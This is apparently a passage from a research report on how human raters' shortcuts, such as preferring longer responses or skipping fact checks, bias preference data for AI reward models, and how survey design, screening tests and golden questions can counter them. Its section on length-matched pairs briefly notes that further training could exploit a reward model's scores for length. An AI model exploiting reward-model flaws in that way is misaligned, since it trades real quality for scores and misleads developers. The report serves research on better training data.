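Restoring the weight on accuracy requires assuming that raters who ignored accuracy would otherwise value it as much as the other raters do. But the raters who check facts may be the ones who care most about them. If those who ignored accuracy would have given it a weight of 1, the average weight would be 1.6, and the careful and balanced answers would score almost the same, at 1.60 and 1.62.

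Choices alone can't show how much raters value an attribute. Xing models the log-odds of a choice as attention × difference in value + a default tendency, and proves that any set of values can fit the pooled choices if attention and defaults are free to vary. In the earlier example, the accurate answer beat the plain one with log-odds of 0.99. That could reflect a difference in value of 2 with attention of about 0.5, a difference of 0.99 with full attention, or no difference in value and a default tendency of 0.99 to pick answers of that kind.

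For dominant attributes, such as length in the earlier example, treating the behaviour as a shortcut usually lowers a weight instead of raising it.

Whether to correct for an ignored attribute can depend on the attribute. If the developer told raters to check the facts, accuracy was meant to count, so it is reasonable to restore its missing weight. If some raters ignore whether an answer is formal or casual, a weight of zero probably describes what they want better than a restored weight would.

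Personalised reward models usually treat raters' shortcuts as preferences by default. LoRe and EM-DPO learn to predict the choices of each rater or type of rater, so they treat a habit of not checking facts as a lack of interest in accuracy. A rater with this habit would then get a language model that was not penalised for factual errors in training.

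## Can task design and rater screening reduce shortcuts?

Developers who are still collecting data can try to prevent shortcuts instead of correcting for them afterwards. They can make pairs easier to compare or screen out raters who don't compare them properly. In health surveys, easier comparisons seem to make people consider more attributes. Screening is less promising because most of the usual tests detect people who answer at random but miss anyone who follows a shortcut consistently.

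### Fewer differences to compare

Survey designers can simplify a choice by giving both options the same level of some attributes, a technique called attribute overlap. If two treatments have the same cost and side effects, respondents only have to compare the remaining attributes, and someone who usually decides on cost has to use another attribute. The diabetes survey in *Analysis of patients preferences in type 2 diabetes mellitus second-line drug treatment* described treatments by eight attributes but asked respondents to compare only five in each task. It listed the other three above the options, with the same level for every treatment.

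Jiang, Street and colleagues (2025), in *How do Design Characteristics Affect Respondent Engagement?*, asked 1,432 Australians to each make 21 choices between health states described by the five attributes of the EQ-5D-5L. They constructed the choice tasks with four methods, each of which produced one design without overlap and one in which two attributes were equal in every pair. They randomly assigned each respondent to one of the eight designs and estimated attendance with the equality-constrained latent class model. The table shows the estimated shares without and with overlap.

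| Construction method | Considered all five attributes | Considered only one | Considered none |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generator-developed | 28.4% → 30.8% | 45.3% → 0% | 15.0% → 21.5% |
| Ngene | 24.6% → 54.2% | 27.5% → 0% | 8.5% → 22.9% |
| SAS | 22.3% → 49.4% | 33.1% → 0% | 12.3% → 17.6% |
| Bayesian, in R | 22.6% → 28.2% | 22.2% → 8.4% | 17.8% → 14.1% |

Full attendance rose with all four methods, but each design had only about 180 respondents, so sampling error alone makes these shares uncertain by six or seven percentage points either way. The gains with Ngene and SAS, which use the same algorithm, are too large to be chance, but the other two gains could be.

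The fall in the share of people who considered only one attribute matters most for dominant attributes. It fits the idea that people need a second attribute when the options tie on their favourite one. The shares of zero are approximate, because the researchers generally dropped classes with an estimated share below 5%.

However, the share of people who seemed to ignore every attribute rose with three of the four methods, most clearly with Ngene. Some people who used to decide on one attribute may have picked at random when the options were tied on it. The model may also count weak preferences as non-attendance, since options that differ in fewer ways are usually closer in value. Jiang and colleagues accept that their estimates of non-attendance may be upper limits.

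Jonker, Donkers and colleagues (2018), in *Attribute level overlap (and color coding) can reduce task complexity*, randomly assigned 3,320 Dutch adults to five versions of a survey. When three of the five attributes were equal in each pair, the dropout rate fell from 13.7% to 9.6%, and scale, or choice consistency, rose by 30%. Adding shades of purple, with darker shades for worse health, reduced dropout to 7.3% and raised scale by more than 60% compared with the plain version. Someone who picked the better option 73% of the time in the plain version would pick it 79% of the time with the overlap alone and 83% with both changes.

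In *Effect of Level Overlap and Color Coding on Attribute Non-Attendance* (2018), the same team estimated that respondents considered, on average, two of the five attributes in the plain version, three with either overlap or colour coding, and four with both. The class shares from the Australian survey imply a similar rise, from 2.2–2.7 attributes without overlap to 3.0–3.5 with it.

Overlap removes some statistical information, because a choice gives no information about an attribute that is equal in both options. With three of five attributes equal, each attribute differs in only 40% of tasks on average. When options are close in value, the information in a choice grows with the square of scale. A 30% higher scale therefore gives 0.4 × 1.3² = 68% as much information about each weight as the plain version, and a 60% higher scale gives 102%. By this rough calculation, the higher scale makes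 up for the lost information only when overlap is combined with colour coding, though overlap alone may still be worthwhile for reducing bias.

### Matched and edited AI responses

The health results suggest two substitutes for holding rows equal, since AI responses have no rows. A developer could sample many responses to a prompt and pair those of similar length. Or they could take one response, change a single fact or the tone of a paragraph, and highlight the changed sentences, much as the Dutch survey did with colour.

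Matching responses on length stops raters from choosing by length, but it doesn't make them check facts. In the earlier example, 70% of raters pick the more accurate response 73% of the time, and the other 30% almost always pick the longer one. If that 30% pick at random when lengths match, raters overall pick the more accurate response 66% of the time, and the fitted weight of accuracy stays at 0.67. The weight rises to 1 only if the 30% start judging accuracy as the others do.

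A dataset of only length-matched pairs would contain no information about the value of length. The reward model would still score long responses, and further training could exploit whatever scores it happened to give them. Matching also removes pairs in which the better answer is longer because it covers more. The developer would therefore have to include some pairs that differ in length.

In an edited pair, the changed sentence may no longer fit the text around it, and the reward model could learn to detect the bad fit instead of the error. Highlighting makes errors easier to find than in ordinary use, which helps if the developer wants accuracy to count. But if two answers differ only in formality, a rater who doesn't care about formality still has to pick one, and might favour the formal answer for lack of any other reason. Letting raters say they have no preference would reduce this risk.

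### Reminders, training and wording

A cheaper approach is to tell people to pay attention. Kassie, Zeleke and colleagues (2022), in *Would a simple attention-reminder in discrete choice experiments affect heuristics*, interviewed 960 farm households in Ethiopia about facilities at livestock markets, such as a veterinary clinic and a watering trough. After the sixth of 12 choices, the interviewer said that some earlier respondents hadn't paid attention to every facility, and that the researchers expected people to do so. Respondents were more likely to consider every facility in the last six choices, and their willingness to pay changed significantly for two of the eight facilities.

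Everyone heard the reminder at the same point, so practice could also explain the change. Some respondents may have done what they thought the interviewer expected, including giving weight to services they didn't care about. Giving the reminder to a random half of respondents would separate its effect from that of practice, but not from that of wanting to comply.

Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, tried to make people choose the way a learning algorithm assumes they do. Participants compared short paths of a vehicle across a grid, where the vehicle lost points for moving and gained them for reaching a goal. The partial return preference model adds up the points scored along a path, while the regret model measures how far the path falls short of the best possible decisions. A path that collects a coin while driving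 away from the goal can score well on partial return but poorly on regret.

The researchers first taught all participants the scoring rules, so the participants knew which path each model favoured. The table shows how often their choices matched the intended model in the control group and with the intervention.

| Intervention | Partial return | Regret |
|---|---|---|
| Showing each path's partial return or regret | 48.6% → 75.3% | 55.9% → 75.8% |
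| Training people to use the model | 53.7% → 75.5% | 68.8% → 75.4% |
| Training in one game, choices in another | 60.0% → 86.3% | 72.9% → 72.6% |
| Changing the question | 54.8% → 65.2% | 69.9% → 68.7% |

The first row comes from about 40 people per group and the others from only 9 or 10. For the last row, the researchers replaced "Which path do you prefer?" with a question about immediate outcomes or one about good decision-making. Training for regret didn't carry over to a new game, possibly because it was tiring. Participants who learned regret rated the difficulty of staying focused at 2.4 out of 7, compared with 1.2 for those who learned partial return.

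Choices that fit the model better didn't always produce a better reward. Even after people were trained to choose by partial return, the rewards learned from their choices still often led to poor driving. Adding 50 artificial comparisons of a kind missing from the data improved the results, so the selection of pairs had been part of the problem.

These experiments are encouraging about training, but their results don't transfer directly to raters of AI responses. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues note that most language-model training concerns single responses, for which the different preference models largely coincide. They also knew the true reward because they had taught it. If a developer taught raters that accuracy counts twice as much as polish, their choices would show how well they had learned the rule but little about their own tastes. Teaching raters to check each factual claim before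 choosing would interfere less, because they could still decide how much an error matters.

### Tests that people can fail

Health researchers often test whether respondents answer sensibly. A dominance test, like the extra task in the German bowel cancer survey, pairs an option with a worse one, and a repeat test shows the same task twice. *Assessing Rationality in Discrete Choice Experiments in Health* (Tervonen, Schmidt-Ott and colleagues, 2018) reviewed 112 health choice experiments published in 2015, of which 28 included a dominance test. Between 0% and 21% of respondents chose the worse option, so the German survey's 41.7% was unusually high.

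Some failures on dominance tests are expected, because a logit model predicts that people will occasionally choose the worse option. Tervonen and colleagues compared observed and predicted failures for 15 test tasks and found significantly more than predicted in only two. Suppose 10% of respondents answer at random and the rest fail a dominance test 5% of the time. Excluding everyone who fails would remove half of the random respondents, who make up 5% of the sample, along with another 4.5% of the sample who were not answering at random.

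Dominance tests are even worse at finding shortcuts, because people who choose lexicographically pass them too. Repeat tests can increase the share of raters who use shortcuts. Suppose the 70% of raters who choose by accuracy and the 30% who almost always choose by length see the same pair twice, and one response is more accurate while the other is longer. The accuracy raters repeat their choice 61% of the time, and the length raters 98% of the time. If the developer keeps only raters who repeat their choice, length raters make up 41% of those who remain, and 64% after three such tests with different pairs.

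Pearce, Harrison and colleagues (2020), in *Respondent Understanding in Discrete Choice Experiments*, reviewed 75 health studies and noted that most assessments of understanding cover only one component, such as consistency. Very few of the studies considered whether respondents were engaged.

Asking people whether they paid attention is an unreliable substitute. Watson, Porteous and colleagues (2019), in *Mode and Frame Matter*, gave the same survey about pharmacies to at least 1,000 people in each of four British samples. About 74% of people from two internet panels said they had considered every attribute, compared with 64% of people interviewed at home. Yet the panel members took about 16 minutes on average, while the people interviewed at home took about 22. The panel members may have read faster or overstated their attention.

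### Should researchers delete people who fail?

In the review by Tervonen and colleagues, 46% of the studies with a dominance test excluded respondents because of it. Lancsar and Louviere (2006), in *Deleting 'irrational' responses from discrete choice experiments*, argue against routine exclusion. Researchers had deleted people who failed dominance tests or seemed to choose lexicographically, but some of these people may have had valid preferences. MacDonald and colleagues' follow-up questions support this concern, since many people gave other reasons for failing a test. Deletion also reduces statistical power and can make a sample less representative. Lancsar and Louviere add that random utility models may handle such answers, since they already allow for noise.

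Jiang and colleagues make the case for some deletion. They recommend excluding respondents who seem to ignore every attribute, because their choices probably don't reflect preferences. They had other evidence that these people were less engaged:

| | Considered all attributes | Considered some | Considered none |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median time for 21 choices | 6.3 minutes | 5.0 minutes | 3.2 minutes |
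| Always picked the same side | 0.4% | 1.2% | 3.9% |
| Said they considered the whole description | 82.5% | 71.3% | 55.6% |

The 3.2 minutes average about nine seconds per choice, which is quick for comparing two health states. But these respondents were more likely to be male, young and single, so excluding them would change whose preferences the survey represents.

Leaving random answers in the data has a limited effect on the ratio of weights. The Australian survey classed 16% of respondents as ignoring everything. If the same share of raters choose at random, and the true weights are 2 for accuracy and 1 for polish, then comparisons that differ in one attribute give weights of 1.52 and 0.82. Their ratio is 1.85 instead of 2. Removing these raters would help a little, if the developer could identify them reliably.

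The two sides disagree less about people who consider only some attributes. Jiang and colleagues recommend only checking whether the results change when those people are excluded. In their survey, when they analyzed only people who considered every attribute, mobility became less important and anxiety and depression more important. Mobility was in the first row and anxiety and depression in the last, so some people may have stopped reading early. This is a plausible sign of a shortcut, but it doesn't show who took one.

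Filtering out inconsistent raters changed many harm labels in PluriHarms, so developers face the same risk of changing whose views count. It therefore seems right to be cautious about removing raters in reward modelling too, unless several signs indicate that someone was answering at random.

### Golden questions and attentive users

Golden questions are tasks with known answers that a developer mixes in with the ordinary ones. Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, analyse a contract that pays raters a bonus if they do well enough on n golden questions. Even a few dozen questions do not make the outcome almost certain, because raters who know they will comfortably pass can reduce their effort until they are just above the threshold, where luck still matters. The variance of the outcome then shrinks only in proportion to 1/√(n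 log n), so going from 25 questions to 100 reduces it by a factor of about 2.4.

Liu and colleagues conclude that golden questions should have clear answers and look like ordinary tasks. They suggest choosing the pairs where an existing reward model is most confident, possibly with experts checking the selection. In most of the six datasets they tested, the model predicted human choices correctly more than 90% of the time on the tenth of pairs where it was most confident.

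An experiment with 90 online workers compared golden questions with questions containing an explicit instruction, such as to select the first option. The golden questions better separated workers who were accurate on the remaining tasks from those who weren't. Golden questions can therefore help sort raters, but the experiment didn't measure whether a bonus makes anyone work harder.

Using a reward model to select golden questions could also encourage shortcuts. If the model learned to favour length from earlier raters, many of its most confident predictions will be for pairs in which the preferred response is much longer. A rater who always picks the longer response would do well on those pairs and earn the bonus.

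Golden questions are hard to use with members of the public, who write their own prompts. *Users as Annotators* proposes showing each user one response from a stronger language model and one from a weaker model. A user with attentiveness η picks the stronger model's response to prompt x with probability

1/2 + η × (p(x) − 1/2)

where p(x) is the share of people who would prefer it if everyone judged carefully. A user with η = 1 follows this probability, and one with η = 0 tosses a coin. If the stronger model wins 74% of careful comparisons on average, a fully attentive user picks it 74% of the time and a user with η = 0.2 does so 55% of the time.

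The developer has to know how much better the stronger model is. A user who picks it 60% of the time could be fully attentive if its response is better in 60% of comparisons, or have an attentiveness of 0.2 if its response is better in all of them. The paper suggests having experts label a few dozen pairs to find out.

Its main tests simulated 400 users who made 50 choices each, using a reward model in place of careful judgement. Keeping the most attentive 80% of users raised the trained model's win rate against the original from 63% to 67% in one test and from 67% to 68% in another. When both responses came from the same language model, filtering didn't help, because everyone picks each side about half the time.

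These simulated users were either attentive or random. A user who always picks the longer response could look highly attentive, because stronger models may also write longer responses. If the stronger model's response is longer in 90% of pairs, this user picks it about 90% of the time, compared with 74% for a careful user. The filter would keep the user who chooses by length and might drop some careful ones. Liu and colleagues' models of effort for comparisons have the same limitation, because low effort makes choices more random but never makes them depend on something else, such as length.

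### Checks that a shortcut fails

A check can detect a consistent shortcut only if the correct answer differs from the one the shortcut produces. Suppose experts have established which of two responses is more accurate. A careful rater gives accuracy a weight of 2 and ignores length, while another rater picks the longer response 99% of the time. The table shows how often each rater would pass four kinds of check.

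| Check | Careful rater | Random rater | Length rater |
|---|---|---|---|
| Makes the same choice twice when the accurate response is shorter | 79% | 50% | 98% |
| Picks the accurate response when it is longer | 88% | 50% | 99% |
| Picks the accurate response when lengths match | 88% | 50% | 50% |
| Picks the accurate response when it is shorter | 88% | 50% | 1% |

The length rater does better than the careful rater on the first two checks but fails the last nearly every time. Three pairs of the last kind would identify most length raters, because the length rater almost always gets at least two of them wrong, while the careful rater does so only 4% of the time. An instruction to select the first option wouldn't help, because a length rater can follow it as easily as any other rater.

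Raters who never check facts but have no other strong habit are harder to find. They would pass about half of the test pairs whose answers match in length and polish, so the developer would need many such pairs to detect them. The developer would also need some pairs that differ only in polish to tell these raters from those who choose at random.

Failing these checks doesn't prove that a rater is saving effort, but if the guidelines ask for accuracy, the developer can reasonably retrain the rater and repeat the check with new pairs before discarding any data. A bonus based on the checks could also encourage raters to verify facts, but if the checks cover only factual errors, raters may learn that clarity and tone don't count.
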